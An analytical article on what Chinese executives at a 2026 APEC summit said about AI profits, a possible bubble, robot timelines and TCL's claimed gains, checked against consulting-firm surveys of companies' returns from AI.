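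Xiaomi hopes to earn this back through its devices. It has been one of the world's three largest phone makers for six years, and its platform has 1.16 billion connected devices, including many lamps, air purifiers and other household goods. To recover 20 billion yuan a year, it would need about 17 yuan of extra annual profit per device. That is a small amount, but the owner of a lamp pays Xiaomi nothing after buying it. Selling a new kind of phone, car or robot would be a far easier way to earn the money, so Lei has a strong interest in his forecast being right.

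Xiaomi may also be adding to the problem Lei described. It develops its own large models, called MiMo, and in September it released MiMo-V2.6 as an open model at between a twentieth and a sixtieth of the price of comparable foreign models, according to Caixin. Xiaomi can afford to earn little from a model if it helps sell phones and cars. A company that sells only tokens has to compete with that price and can't make up the lost income with other products.

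## What did the other Chinese executives say about AI?

Lei Jun expected a disruptive moment for products such as humanoid robots by about 2030. Wang Xingxing, whose company Unitree already sells such robots, thought it might come in 2027. On the AI panel, Wang described 2026 as "most exciting". He said the public sees only the progress above the water and the currents below are much stronger, by which he seems to have meant research that hasn't yet reached any product.

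Wang said robots' biggest problem is still generalisation, a model's ability to cope with situations it didn't meet in training. According to Yicai, he wants to send the same robot, running the same model, into thousands of homes and have it start work immediately. Today's robots usually need new training for each new place, as Xiaomi's tidying robot did. Wang thought that advances around the world this year had brought a breakthrough close, but he named no model and gave no test result.

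Robot makers like Unitree build tens of thousands of machines a year. Wang said that after a breakthrough they might have to build millions or tens of millions, which would strain manufacturing, reliability and after-sales service. If one robot in 20 needs a repair each month, a company with 30,000 robots in use has to arrange 1,500 repairs a month, and a company with 3 million has to arrange 150,000, many of them in homes where nobody knows how to open the machine.

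Wang also said that robots might need far more computing power than most people imagine. If he is right about both the demand and the date, robots could use data centre capacity that other customers leave idle, but a breakthrough in the mid-2030s would come too late to make use of the chips bought in 2026.

Zhou Jian of UBTech, a rival robot maker, gave a much longer timescale. 央广网 reports him as saying that world industry might change greatly if humanoids could do flexible work on a large scale in the next 20 to 30 years. The two men could both be right, because a model can improve long before factories reorganise around it. Zhou's timescale matters more to investors, since large sales depend on that reorganisation. Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, according to 中国宁波网, and its share price depends heavily on robots it has yet to sell, so the timescale matters particularly to its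 shareholders.

### Warnings about the robot industry

In November 2025, Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's state economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the humanoid robot industry had to balance speed against the risk of a bubble. She said that China had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She welcomed the innovation but warned that companies might crowd the market with very similar products and leave less room for research.

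Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist at GSR Ventures, had been blunter that March, when he said his fund was selling its stakes in humanoid robot companies because he saw no clear way for them to make money. In his view, many of their customers existed only in the imagination of the companies' chief executives.

Unitree's sales at the time gave him some support. The company said in September 2025 that all the humanoids it had sold the year before had gone to research, education and consumers. Those buyers paid for their robots, but a university that buys one to study doesn't need it to do a useful job, and the number of universities limits that market.

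Wang's forecast helps explain how overinvestment could happen, though he didn't warn of it. Suppose a factory for humanoid robots costs 2 billion yuan and lasts five years, or 400 million yuan a year. A company that opens it one year before the breakthrough wastes 400 million yuan, but a company that waits may lose its customers to a rival whose factory is ready. Building early can therefore make sense for each company, but if dozens do it, they will be able to make far more robots than anybody wants, even if Wang is right about the technology.

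Wang also told the panel that China is strong in manufacturing but weaker in the most advanced models, computing and talent. He gave this as a reason for countries to work together. This weakness also means that the breakthrough may happen abroad, in which case Chinese companies would have plenty of factories but need a foreign model.

### Robin Zeng's question to Robin Li

During the business dialogue, Robin Zeng of CATL asked Robin Li a question between the moderator's. 凤凰网 reports that he asked whether AI models were good enough yet, which sounds like a challenge to Li's whole industry.

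证券时报 published a longer, milder version of Zeng's remarks. In it, he said he was interested in whether AI could speed up scientific research, and asked whether today's research models were good enough and whether anyone had built an "AI Einstein". Neither outlet reports him saying anything about the cost of AI, its returns or a bubble, and most of his other remarks were about batteries.

Li replied that no real AI Einstein had appeared. He brought up recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps make a better version of itself, which then does the same. He said that if AI can do this, many breakthroughs will follow, especially in science. Beijing News reports that he went a little further, saying AI's ability to improve itself is already growing in scientific work.

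Li thought that, for now, AI was much better at solving problems than at finding them. It could work on a clearly defined problem for days or even months. 凤凰网 adds that he also considered it weak at verifying answers.

This weakness matters more in some subjects than in others. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but batteries take longer to test. Zeng told the same session that CATL was trying to store 350 watt-hours in each kilogram of battery so that it could power electric aircraft. Testing whether a new cell survives 1,000 charges takes 500 days at two charges a day. Software can estimate a cell's life from its early charges, but an aircraft maker would probably still want the full test. So even if an AI Einstein found the right material in an afternoon, CATL might not earn anything from it for years.

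Li also offered to work with Zeng on batteries for AI computing, according to Beijing News, which mentions no contract, price or date. The idea makes sense because data centres use batteries to keep running during a power cut and to smooth out their power demand when thousands of chips start or stop at once. The batteries can also store solar power for the night. CATL would profit from these orders whether or not the AI made money. If companies stopped building data centres, CATL would lose future orders, but unlike a maker of AI chips, it could sell the same kind of product to a solar farm.

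### TCL's 2.5 billion yuan

Li Dongsheng, the founder of TCL, said AI had brought the company about 2.5 billion yuan. Robin Li and Lei Jun had not put a figure on AI's benefits.

Reports differ on how long TCL took to gain about 2.5 billion yuan from AI. 郑 (2026), in *TCL董事长李东生：AI已带来约25亿元效益*, wrote that TCL CSOT, the group's display-making arm, began to introduce large AI models five years ago and that these had produced that amount, which seems to mean five years of gains at one subsidiary. But 澎湃新闻's *TCL李东生：AI提升生产效率，近三年累计创造约25亿元的效益* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *TCL董事长李东生：AI累计创造约25亿元综合效益* (2026) both give the figure as a total for the last three years.

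Three years is almost certainly right, because TCL had been using the figure for months. 网易智能's *TCL展示AI赋能产业实践成果* (2026) reported it in June as a three-year total. 财讯网's *超越Gemini 3.1 Pro与GPT-5.5 high，TCL华星星智X-Intelligence大模型持续巩固显示领域全球领先优势* (2026), a promotional text from July, gave the same three-year total for TCL as a whole. The five years come from another sentence in Li Dongsheng's speech. 看点时报's *李东生在2026年APEC谈AI落地* (2026) quotes him as saying that TCL started bringing AI into CSOT's production five years ago. 郑's report, a news flash of a few lines, probably combined the two statements.

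An older figure raises a different doubt. Huang (2024), in *TCL sounds the drum for AI warfare*, put the benefit at 540 million yuan.

| Report | Date | Benefit, in yuan | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | December 2024 | 540 million | Unclear |
| 网易智能 | June 2026 | More than 2.5 billion | Three years |
| 财讯网 | July 2026 | More than 2.5 billion | Three years |
| 凤凰网科技 | November 2026 | About 2.5 billion | Three years |

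If the 540 million was a running total, TCL gained nearly 2 billion yuan from AI in the next 18 months, or about 110 million a month. At that pace, the total should have grown by more than 500 million between June and November, but the figure stayed the same. Li Dongsheng may have repeated an old number. TCL may also have started counting more kinds of benefit after 2024, which would explain part of the growth.

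None of these outlets explains how TCL calculated the sum. TCL calls it a "comprehensive benefit", which isn't a standard accounting term and could include lower costs, extra sales and time saved. 环球网 gives one component, a system that finds, classifies and repairs faults in display panels and brings in more than 50 million yuan a year. Over three years that is about 150 million yuan, or 6 percent of the total.

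看点时报 reports TCL's claims that CSOT now draws up a production plan in 30 minutes instead of seven days, that its inspection system misses 85 percent fewer faults, and that AI has shortened the average development project by one or two months. These could be real improvements, but someone at TCL has to guess what each is worth. A faster plan saves little in planners' wages. It is worth a lot only if machines would otherwise have stood idle, and nobody can observe how long they would have been idle.

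The effect of AI is also hard to separate from other changes a factory makes at the same time. Zhou Qunfei, who runs the glass maker Lens Technology, said her company had raised the share of usable glass products from about 50 percent to more than 90 percent, according to 央广网. She credited the gain to better processes as well as smarter production.

It is also unclear whether TCL subtracted its AI spending from the 2.5 billion yuan gain. If it didn't, and it spent more than 2.5 billion, it lost money on AI.

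Even if the sum is accurate, it is modest for a company of this size, at about 830 million yuan a year. TCL's overseas sales were about 140 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and 凤凰网科技 reports that this was more than half of its total sales. AI's yearly benefit is therefore roughly a quarter of 1 percent of sales.

However, display making has thin margins. TCL Technology, the listed part of the group that owns CSOT, earned 4.52 billion yuan on sales of 184.06 billion in 2025, according to TCL Technology's *TCL TECH 2025 Net Profit Surges 188.8%, Led by Strong Display Performance* (2026). That is a margin of about 2.5 percent. If the whole group earns a similar margin, the benefit from AI is worthwhile but far from revolutionary, at about a tenth of the group's profit before the cost of the AI.

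TCL's experience supports Robin Li's view that applications can create value, but it should worry companies that sell tokens, because a useful application doesn't guarantee revenue for the company that trained the model. CSOT's model is a version of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, adapted for making displays. 财讯网 puts it at about 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest general models have more than a trillion. A company can run a model that small on a few machines of its own. Alibaba has released many versions of Qwen for anyone to use, so if TCL runs one of these itself, it can use the model without buying tokens from Alibaba.

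### Thirty engineers against six with AI

Li Dongsheng also described a recent contest among TCL's staff. Thirty engineers competed on a product design task against six engineers who had a large AI model. The AI team was more efficient in the first round, but its work was lower quality. The second round, held the week before the summit, was a draw.

Beijing News quotes him as predicting that after a third or fourth round the model "will certainly be smarter than people", although people would still matter a great deal. 看点时报 quotes him as saying only that AI will keep getting stronger and that human experience and creativity are irreplaceable. That article reads like company publicity, so Beijing News's blunter version is probably closer to what he said on stage.

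The potential gain looks large. If six engineers with AI can do the work of 30, the other 24 can do something else. At a hypothetical cost of 400,000 yuan per engineer per year, that frees 9.6 million yuan worth of labor a year, and TCL gains as long as the AI costs less than that.

The contest's biggest flaw is that it had no third team of six engineers without AI. Thirty people don't finish a design five times as fast as six, because they have to divide the work, wait for one another and settle arguments. Six good engineers might have come close to the 30 without AI, in which case the AI helped much less than it seemed to. TCL could test this by adding such a team to the next round.

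None of the reports names the product, the judges or the price of the AI, or explains how TCL scored a draw. It is also unclear why the AI team did better the second time. TCL may have improved the model, or the six engineers may have learned how to use it. If practice made the difference, other companies should expect disappointing results when they first adopt AI and better ones later.

### Li Dongsheng's two warnings

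Li Dongsheng warned of two AI risks, neither of them a bubble. The first was monopoly. 财新网's *TCL李东生：警惕AI技术垄断 防范技术失控* (2026) reports that he called the idea of "winner takes all" in AI dangerous. He thought it reflected the wish of a few companies and certain countries to monopolise the technology and to restrict or block others' access to it. He didn't name them, but Chinese officials often use similar language about American export controls on advanced chips, so his audience could easily have inferred that the United States was one of the countries.

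TCL has a practical reason to worry about access to other companies' models, because it built its own on one of them. If developers stopped releasing models that others can adapt, TCL would have to pay whatever they charged or train a model from scratch.

A false belief in "winner takes all" could help cause a bubble, though Li Dongsheng didn't make this link himself. Suppose ten companies each believe that the winner will earn 100 billion yuan and the other nine nothing. Each might reasonably spend 10 billion for an equal chance of winning. If the market has room for all ten, competition may push their combined profits far below 100 billion, and most of them will never recover the money.

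His second warning was about AI getting out of control. 雷 (2026), in *TCL李东生：AI技术发展不能“走火入魔”，需各方加强协同合作防止技术失控*, reports that he wanted countries and companies to work together to prevent AI from harming people. His phrase *zou huo ru mo* comes from martial arts and meditation, where it describes someone who trains incorrectly and loses control of body or mind. He gave no example of such harm and proposed no specific rule.

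This worry differs from Robin Li's. He fears that AI will do too little for the companies that pay for it, whereas an AI system would have to be very capable to escape control. Li Dongsheng also showed no sign of wanting the industry to spend less. According to 看点时报, TCL used the summit to promote its screens as the place where people will interact with AI, and its solar panels as a source of power for AI computing.

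### Dai Wenyuan on companies still testing AI

Dai Wenyuan, who founded and runs Fourth Paradigm, which builds AI systems for other businesses, made a point closer to Robin Li's complaint. *弥合“AI鸿沟”，APEC共筑开放创新与治理新底座* (高, 2026) quotes him as saying, in an interview during the APEC meetings, that many companies are still checking whether AI is worth having.

Dai thinks a company has to cross at least three thresholds before AI makes it more productive. The first is that AI must become part of a core process and meet a real need. A hypothetical insurer that uses AI only to summarise customers' letters saves a clerk ten minutes, but each claim still waits two days for an assessor, so customers notice no difference. To cross the first threshold, the insurer would have to use AI to deal with the whole claim.

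The second is to combine a general model with the company's own data, knowledge and experience. A general model can explain what insurance is, but it has no information on the wording of this company's policies or which garages have sent the company false bills.

To cross the third, AI has to move from advising people to carrying out tasks. The insurer's agent might pay small claims itself and pass large ones to an assessor. It would need access to the company's systems, limits on what it may do, and people who check its work. Dai said companies must separate what a model can do from what they allow it to do. An employee can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about a claim, but an agent that makes the same mistake will already have paid the money out.

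Dai also gave three signs that a company has really adopted AI:

- The project has a place in the regular annual budget.
- It runs through the whole of a core business process.
- The company can measure its value.

The budget is the most useful sign for anyone worried about a bubble, because it shows that the trial is over. It isn't foolproof, since large companies keep paying for plenty of software that hardly anybody uses. The third sign should also require the value to be positive after costs, because a company can measure a project's value precisely and find that it loses money. Even TCL's five years of AI in its factories don't clearly meet that standard, because its 2.5 billion yuan figure may not account for what the AI cost.

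In Dai's experience, companies already use AI on a large scale to write software, generate video and run business agents. He sells business agents, so he has a commercial interest in saying they are widely used. Self-interest is less likely to explain his view that many companies are still testing AI, because a seller would normally prefer to say that other companies have already bought it.

Liao Lin, the chairman of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, described a related problem for customers. He told the AI panel that the bank had to balance the speed of technological change against the length of its investment cycle, according to Beijing News. A bank may need two years to choose, test and install a new system, and by then the model inside it will be badly out of date. If the bank waits for a better model, it will face the same choice again a few months later. This gives a cautious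 customer a reason to keep testing even when it believes AI works.

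## Who warned of a bubble, and did the executives agree?

The table compares eight Chinese executives who spoke about AI's earnings, limits or risks. Seven spoke on stage on 17 November, and Dai Wenyuan gave an interview during the APEC meetings. "No" under "Bubble" means the press does not quote the speaker using the word.

| Speaker | Company sells | "Bubble"? | What is going wrong | What holds AI back | Remedy |
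|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | Search advertising, models, cloud computing | Yes | Companies that use AI aren't earning more | Too few suitable uses; outdated organisation | Better applications; work rebuilt around agents |
| Lei Jun, Xiaomi | Phones, appliances, cars | No | Spending is huge and few companies make money | Few usable settings | AI in phones, cars, robots and factories |
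| Dai Wenyuan, Fourth Paradigm | AI systems for businesses | No | Many companies are still testing AI | Missing company data, workflow and permissions | AI inside core processes, with limits on what it may do |
| Li Dongsheng, TCL | Televisions, display panels, solar equipment | No | A few may monopolise AI; AI may escape control | Blocked access to technology | Cooperation between countries and companies |
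| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Robots | No | Nothing financial | Robot models can't cope with new places | A better model; international cooperation |
| Zhou Jian, UBTech | Humanoid robots | No | Nothing financial | Humanoids can't yet do flexible work on a large scale | None reported |
| Robin Zeng, CATL | Batteries | No | Nothing financial | Perhaps the models, which he asked about | None reported |
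| Liao Lin, ICBC | Banking | No | AI changes faster than a bank can invest | Investment cycles, organisation, risk | A balance between new technology and all three |

Only Robin Li warned of a bubble, and his warning does not fully fit the strict definition, in which a bubble ends in a sharp fall. No outlet quotes him describing a crash or saying who would lose money. Lei and Dai described weak returns but did not predict a collapse in investment. Li Dongsheng warned of monopoly and loss of control. The other four gave no warning about AI's returns, though Liao described a difficulty with timing, and Yicai reported Wang as saying that safety would become a serious problem as robots entered more places.

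Robin Li and Lei Jun agree less than they seem to. Li was complaining about customers' profits, while Lei said that few companies make money from AI, and he may well have been including the companies that sell it. In the invented example of the parcel company, the customer lost money on AI at the original price of tokens, which fits Li's complaint. Once the price halved, the model company lost money, which fits Lei's. An industry can have both problems at once, but a price cut that helps the customers makes the sellers' problem worse.

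### Are the models or their uses holding AI back?

Robin Li told the AI panel that large models are already very capable but that the way companies are organised hasn't kept up. Lei also thought models had advanced quickly while there were still few settings in which to use them. Wang, who was on the same panel as Li, was still waiting for a model good enough for a robot to work in an unfamiliar home.

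Yicai judged that Li and Wang don't contradict each other, because they are discussing different stages of the industry. That is mostly right, since office agents work with text and software, which are much the same in every company. Robots have to cope with a different kitchen in every home, and reorganising the household won't teach them to open unfamiliar cupboards.

Li doesn't think the models are good enough for everything either. When Zeng asked him about science, he conceded that no AI Einstein had appeared. So his claim that models can do more than they are being used for applies best to ordinary business work.

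Even there, it is hard to tell a weak model from a missing use. Suppose the hypothetical insurer pays an average of 2,000 yuan per claim, and its agent wrongly pays 2 claims in 100. The mistakes cost an average of 40 yuan per claim handled. If a human assessor costs 30 yuan per claim and makes no mistakes, the insurer keeps the assessor, and an executive could say that AI has no use in this business. If a better model wrongly pays only 2 claims in 1,000, the mistakes cost 4 yuan per claim, and the agent is worth using if its tokens cost less than 26 yuan per claim. The insurer would then have a new use for AI without having changed its organisation.

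This also complicates Dai's point about permissions. He separates what a model can do from what a company allows it to do, as a careful company should, but how much the insurer allows will depend on how often the model is wrong. Otherwise, Dai and Robin Li nearly agree. Both want companies to use AI throughout a whole process and give it the knowledge that experienced staff carry in their heads.

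Li Dongsheng's contest between engineers is harder to reconcile with Robin Li's view. The AI team's weaker designs in the first round suggest that the model itself may have been the obstacle, and Li Dongsheng expects it to overtake people soon. If he is right, better models will remove some of the trouble that Robin Li blames on organisation, but not all of it, because even a much better model would need to be given details such as which depot scans parcels late.

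The disagreement matters most to a company deciding what to do now. If a much better model is coming soon, waiting is sensible, but Robin Li urged everyone to start early. A company can partly avoid the choice by starting with work that will help with any model. Written records of what staff know will still be useful in 2028, but a system built tightly around a 2026 model may not be. Liao's bank has this problem, and Beijing News reports that he also saw a need to fit the technology to the bank's organisation, a view close to Li's.

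Mohamed Kande of PwC gave a different answer on the AI panel. According to 唐, he wanted affordable access to computing power and models for every economy, and more investment in training people. Cheaper access would help companies that can't afford AI, but Robin Li was worried about companies that already have it and aren't earning more.

Wang's breakthrough would not open every market to humanoid robots at once, because some countries have concerns that engineers and managers cannot remove. China Newsweek points out that Japan and South Korea want humanoids in factories because their populations are ageing, while Vietnam and Indonesia, which have many factory workers, fear for jobs.

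### When and where do they expect the profit?

| Speaker | What he expects, and when | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Li | Better returns from applications; no date | Software, agents, driverless taxis |
| Lei Jun | A disruptive moment by late 2029 or 2030 | Phones, cars, robots, factories |
| Wang Xingxing | A breakthrough in robot models, perhaps in 2027 | Robots in homes and workplaces |
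| Zhou Jian | Flexible humanoid work on a large scale, in 20 to 30 years | Robots in industry |
| Li Dongsheng | Models that overtake people, after a third or fourth contest | TCL's own factories and design offices |
| Dai Wenyuan | Large-scale use already, in some kinds of work | Software writing, video, business agents |

The dates refer to different events (a better model, a successful product and a reorganised industry), so they conflict less than they appear to. Wang's date is also less firm than a forecast, since Yicai reports that he often asks himself what would matter most if the breakthrough came next year.

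The differences are large for investors. If chips bought in 2026 stay useful for five years, they will last until about 2031. After a breakthrough in 2027, robots could use them for up to four years. Lei's date would leave a year or two, and his disruptive product would still have to find buyers. On Zhou's timescale, data centre owners would have to replace their chips about four times before the large sales arrive. An investor who believes all three men could still lose money by funding data centres too early.

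The executives also seem to disagree about where the profit will be, but nearly all their answers fit Robin Li's claim that value lies in applications. He counts a driverless taxi as an application, so a household robot or TCL's inspection system should count too. His claim is so broad that it is hard to dispute and not much use to anyone choosing between a robot maker and a software company.

Baidu's own experience doesn't yet fit the claim. 凤凰网 reports Li as saying that renting out graphics chips, the processors that do most AI computing, now contributes a larger part of the company's profit. This business is in the cloud layer, so Baidu is currently gaining from customers' demand for computing, whether or not their applications make money. Li may still be right about where the value will end up.

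### Why did they say similar things?

Three of the eight executives complained about returns or customers' doubts, and several stressed practical uses. No outlet quotes any of them asking the industry to spend less, which could have at least four explanations.

The simplest explanation is that they have seen weak returns themselves. Robin Li and Dai sell AI to businesses and can see when customers hesitate or cancel, and Lei pays for AI development at Xiaomi. Some buyers stress results too. China Daily's *Closer cooperation to unlock AI's potential* (2026) reports that Poh-Yian Koh, who runs FedEx in China, wanted "tangible improvements in business performance" and not automation for its own sake. But Koh didn't say that FedEx had failed to get them. The three Chinese executives' remarks are good evidence that the problem exists, but they gave no figures for the whole industry, so it is hard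 to judge how common it is.

Commercial interest explains the executives' remedies better than their complaints, since most of the remedies would benefit the speaker's own company. *APEC李彦宏王兴兴雷军同台谈AI* (2026), from Zhejiang's state broadcaster (中国蓝新闻), ties the views of Robin Li, Wang and Lei to their own companies' work. Expertise would produce the same pattern, though, since a robot maker knows more about robots than about bank software. We can't tell from the remarks alone whether commercial interest or expertise shaped the executives' views.

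Remarks that could hurt the speaker's business, such as Lei's on AI phones and Robin Li's on a bubble, are more informative. 凤凰网 suggests, without evidence, that Li had a subtler motive and wanted to control the story by cooling the industry down before a bubble burst and hurt him.

There was plenty of polite talk about cooperation at the summit, but the Chinese state's role as host explains less of it than it first appears. Such talk is normal at APEC, whoever is hosting, and foreign leaders spoke in the same way. Caixin's *APEC领导人如何看待AI产业发展？* (2026) reports that the leaders of Australia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam told the summit on 18 November that AI's economic potential depends on cross-border cooperation, industrial use, infrastructure and good governance. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, cited an official estimate that AI could add A$116 billion to his country's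 output over ten years.

The setting did not keep Robin Li quiet either. According to press accounts, he used the word "bubble" at the state-hosted summit but not at his own company's conference five days earlier. Lei repeated his complaint about huge spending and few uses to People's Daily, the party's own newspaper, as 钱江视频 reported. No outlet quotes any of the eight criticising Chinese policy. The setting might explain that, but they may also have had no objection to the policy.

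### The "AI Plus" policy

The policy that matters most here is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. It promotes the use of AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council set three targets:

- By 2027, the adoption rate of new AI devices, agents and similar applications should exceed 70 percent.
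- By 2030, it should exceed 90 percent.
- By 2035, China should have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

The document doesn't explain how officials will calculate the adoption rate. The 2027 and 2030 targets measure use, not profit, so a company that buys an agent it doesn't need would presumably still count towards the 70 percent.

The executives' emphasis on applications fits the "AI Plus" policy, but Robin Li was arguing for applications before the policy appeared. At another forum in Shenzhen in November 2023, he called the repeated development of basic large models a great waste of resources and asked for more applications instead. The Chinese government first put "AI Plus" into its annual work report in March 2024. Lei's phrases "AI + phones" and "AI + embodied AI robots" resemble the policy's name, but they may not come from it, because Chinese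 officials and companies have used "plus" this way since the "Internet Plus" plan of 2015. The policy probably gave executives another reason to repeat what they already thought.

"AI Plus" also gives foreign companies a reason to be positive. China Daily reports that executives see it as an opportunity for multinationals, and quotes managers from the clothing company VF and the train maker Alstom on China's strengths as a place to develop AI.

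The policy could also contribute to the problem Robin Li described. Suppose a state-owned company buys 1,000 agents because its managers expect officials to ask about adoption. It spends more on tokens without increasing its profit. The sellers see growing demand and order more chips, but the demand lasts only as long as officials keep asking. None of the eight is on record blaming the policy for weak returns, and their remarks contain no evidence that such purchases are common.

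### How the press reported the same remarks

Readers of different outlets could get opposite impressions of the summit. Reuters' report, which AsiaOne carried, opens with the bubble and the lack of profits, and leaves Li's optimism until the last sentence. AFP's *Head Of China's Baidu Warns of AI 'Bubble' Ahead of APEC Talks* (2026) presents the warning alongside coming talks on AI between the United States and China, quarterly results due that day from the American chip maker Nvidia, and doubts about the global investment boom. That background is useful to investors, but it makes a remark about Li's customers sound like a comment on world markets.

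Xinhua's headline was about enlarging the "cake" of AI cooperation in the region. In the article, 唐 mentions the bubble only as something Li wanted to avoid by finding suitable applications. 唐 omits Li's complaint about flat profits and his doubt about whether adoption was profitable. The article reports that Asia-Pacific companies are among the world's fastest in connecting agents to production, but doesn't give the figure or its source.

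Not all Chinese state media did this. China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, also chose a headline about cooperation, but it gave Li's full argument, including the flat profits, by the fourth paragraph. The host city's television station put the bubble in its headline (深视新闻, *李彦宏：如果企业用了AI但利润却没涨 AI泡沫就有可能成真*, 2026). It softened the argument slightly by reporting that a bubble may follow if companies find that their profits haven't risen, whereas Reuters reported Li saying that most companies' profits already haven't risen.

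Reuters, Yicai, Caixin and AFP all report that Li was talking about "most" companies, while China Daily and The Paper report "many". The wording in China Daily and The Paper is so similar that they may have used the same text, which strengthens the case for "most".

Coverage of Lei's speech was similarly split. National Business Daily took its headline from his remark that relatively few companies make money. *雷军：AI将重塑各个产业，未来几年有望诞生伟大产品* (2026), from 南方网, a news site in Shenzhen's province, led with the great products he expects. Both headlines are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge his view.

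The coverage also made the executives look more united than they were. 中国蓝新闻 put Li, Wang and Lei "on the same stage" in its headline, although Lei spoke on a different panel. Beijing News found a clear consensus among more than ten business leaders that AI has to work with organisation, parts, energy and rules. Li's warning about a bubble fitted that consensus least, and the article left it out, though it mentioned Lei's anxiety about making money.

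## Are companies that use AI earning more from it?

Robin Li gave no figures for his claim that most companies using AI aren't earning more. But the consulting firms PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte had all questioned executives about it in the 14 months before the summit. Their international results mostly support him, though PwC's results for China don't.

### The international surveys

The largest survey, by PwC (2026), asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories how AI had affected their company's revenue and costs over the previous 12 months. Thirty percent reported higher revenue and 26 percent reported lower costs, including 12 percent who reported both. Fifty-six percent reported neither, and 22 percent said AI had raised their costs.

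PwC asked about revenue and costs separately, so a company that sold a little more but spent a lot more on AI still counts among the 30 percent with higher revenue. The share of companies whose profit rose is therefore probably somewhat below the 44 percent that reported at least one gain.

In a McKinsey survey, only 37 percent of respondents said that AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. They came from 97 countries, and 36 percent worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

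That share was about the same as in 2025, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had grown from 38 to 44 percent. This is the best evidence for Li's complaint. There is also little sign that the companies already profiting from AI were earning more from it, since about 6 percent of respondents credited AI with at least 5 percent of EBIT and called its value significant, the same as the year before.

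高 quotes a different McKinsey figure, that 54 percent of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue had scaled AI across the business, compared with about a third of smaller ones. This measures use, so it doesn't show whether the large companies earn more from AI.

Joe Ucuzoglu, Deloitte's global chief executive, cited a new Deloitte study of the Asia-Pacific region at the summit, saying that chief executives were adopting AI eagerly but were frustrated that few had achieved financial returns, 高 reports. He blamed the difficulty of fitting AI into large, complicated organisations, which is close to Li's view.

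He was probably referring to the report on chief executives in APEC economies and India listed on Deloitte's research page, *Our thinking*. The press release in Thailand Business News' *AI is abundant but originality is scarce* (2026), dated the day before Ucuzoglu's panel, describes 7 percent of organisations as "furthest ahead in AI transformation". This ranks organisations by their progress in using AI, which doesn't necessarily make them money.

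The APEC Business Advisory Council was more positive. On 17 November, APEC (2026) announced a council report under the headline "AI is Delivering Results Across APEC". Both messages can be true if the results include faster work or better products, which don't always raise profit.

### Chinese companies did better

PwC published its Chinese results separately in *Innovate to Break Through, Grow with Resilience*. They cover 216 chief executives in mainland China and 54 in Hong Kong, who answered between September and November 2025. Fifty-two percent said AI had raised revenue, and 61 percent reported higher revenue, lower costs or both, compared with 44 percent worldwide.

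The gap is narrower for profit. Seventeen percent of the Chinese executives reported higher revenue and lower costs, 20 percent had higher revenue at the same cost, and 8 percent had lower costs with the same revenue. Together, these 45 percent were clearly better off. Another 15 percent had higher revenue and higher costs, so their profit could have risen or fallen. For example, a company that spends 3 million yuan on AI and gains 10 million in sales loses 1 million if its other costs for those sales are 8 million.

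By this measure, between 45 and 60 percent of the Chinese companies gained. Li's claim that "most" companies aren't earning more is therefore doubtful for China. Some reports of his speech use "many" instead, which would be correct.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, worldwide | 4,454 chief executives | September to November 2025 | 44% saw higher revenue, lower costs or both |
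| PwC, Asia-Pacific | 1,766 chief executives | September to November 2025 | 50% saw at least one of these |
| PwC, mainland China and Hong Kong | 270 chief executives | September to November 2025 | 61% saw at least one of these |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels | May to June 2026 | 37% saw some effect on profit |

Hong Kong raises the Chinese average slightly. PwC found that 58 percent of chief executives there reported higher revenue from AI, which implies about 50 percent for the mainland. With only 270 respondents, the Chinese results could be off by about six percentage points in either direction by chance. That is far too little to explain China's lead over the rest of the world in revenue, but it could explain much of its smaller lead in the share of companies reporting both gains, 17 percent against 12.

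Chinese companies may have gained more because they use AI more. Among mainland chief executives, 44 percent said their companies used it to a large or very large extent in sales, marketing and customer service, which is twice the worldwide share.

Mainland executives may also have judged their own companies generously. Three quarters agreed that their company could attract high-quality AI specialists, compared with 42 percent of executives worldwide, but Wang Xingxing told the summit that talent was one of China's weaknesses.

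Only 5 percent of the same mainland executives were very or extremely confident that their revenue would grow in the next 12 months, compared with 31 percent worldwide. This may explain how half of them could credit AI with extra revenue while Li saw customers whose revenue wasn't growing. If a company's sales fell by 5 percent but would have fallen by 8 percent without AI, then AI brought in extra revenue even though total revenue fell.

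### Returns below expectations

The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a smaller Chinese survey, had less favorable results. Deloitte China and the University of Hong Kong questioned more than 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong. Nearly half said their AI projects had fallen short of expectations, and only one in ten said the projects had exceeded them.

Nobody had expected to lose money, but 9 percent of the projects did. About a third returned less than 10 percent on the money invested, and roughly a fifth returned more than that. The executives considered financial return "not relevant" for another 36 percent, up from 30 percent beforehand. Some of those projects may have been sensible experiments, but several companies seem to have decided that financial return was irrelevant only after they saw the result or found they couldn't measure it.

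These results conflict with PwC's less than they appear to. A project that was expected to return 25 percent and returns 8 percent has fallen short but still makes money. Such a project can contribute to a bubble, though, if investors were counting on the 25 percent.

Deloitte's *Optimism through uncertainty* (2026) reports on a survey of 462 finance chiefs in the region, most of whom answered in March and April 2026. In its release on Southeast Asia, Deloitte found that only 30 percent thought AI was already delivering at least as much value as they had expected.

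### What executives can't see

All of these figures are executives' opinions, and no company's accounts show what it would have earned without AI. TCL's unexplained 2.5 billion yuan would presumably count as a gain in PwC's survey.

More than a quarter of the McKinsey respondents who described their own use of AI were midlevel managers or individual contributors, many of whom may not know what affects their company's profit. They can better judge their own work, and 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive.

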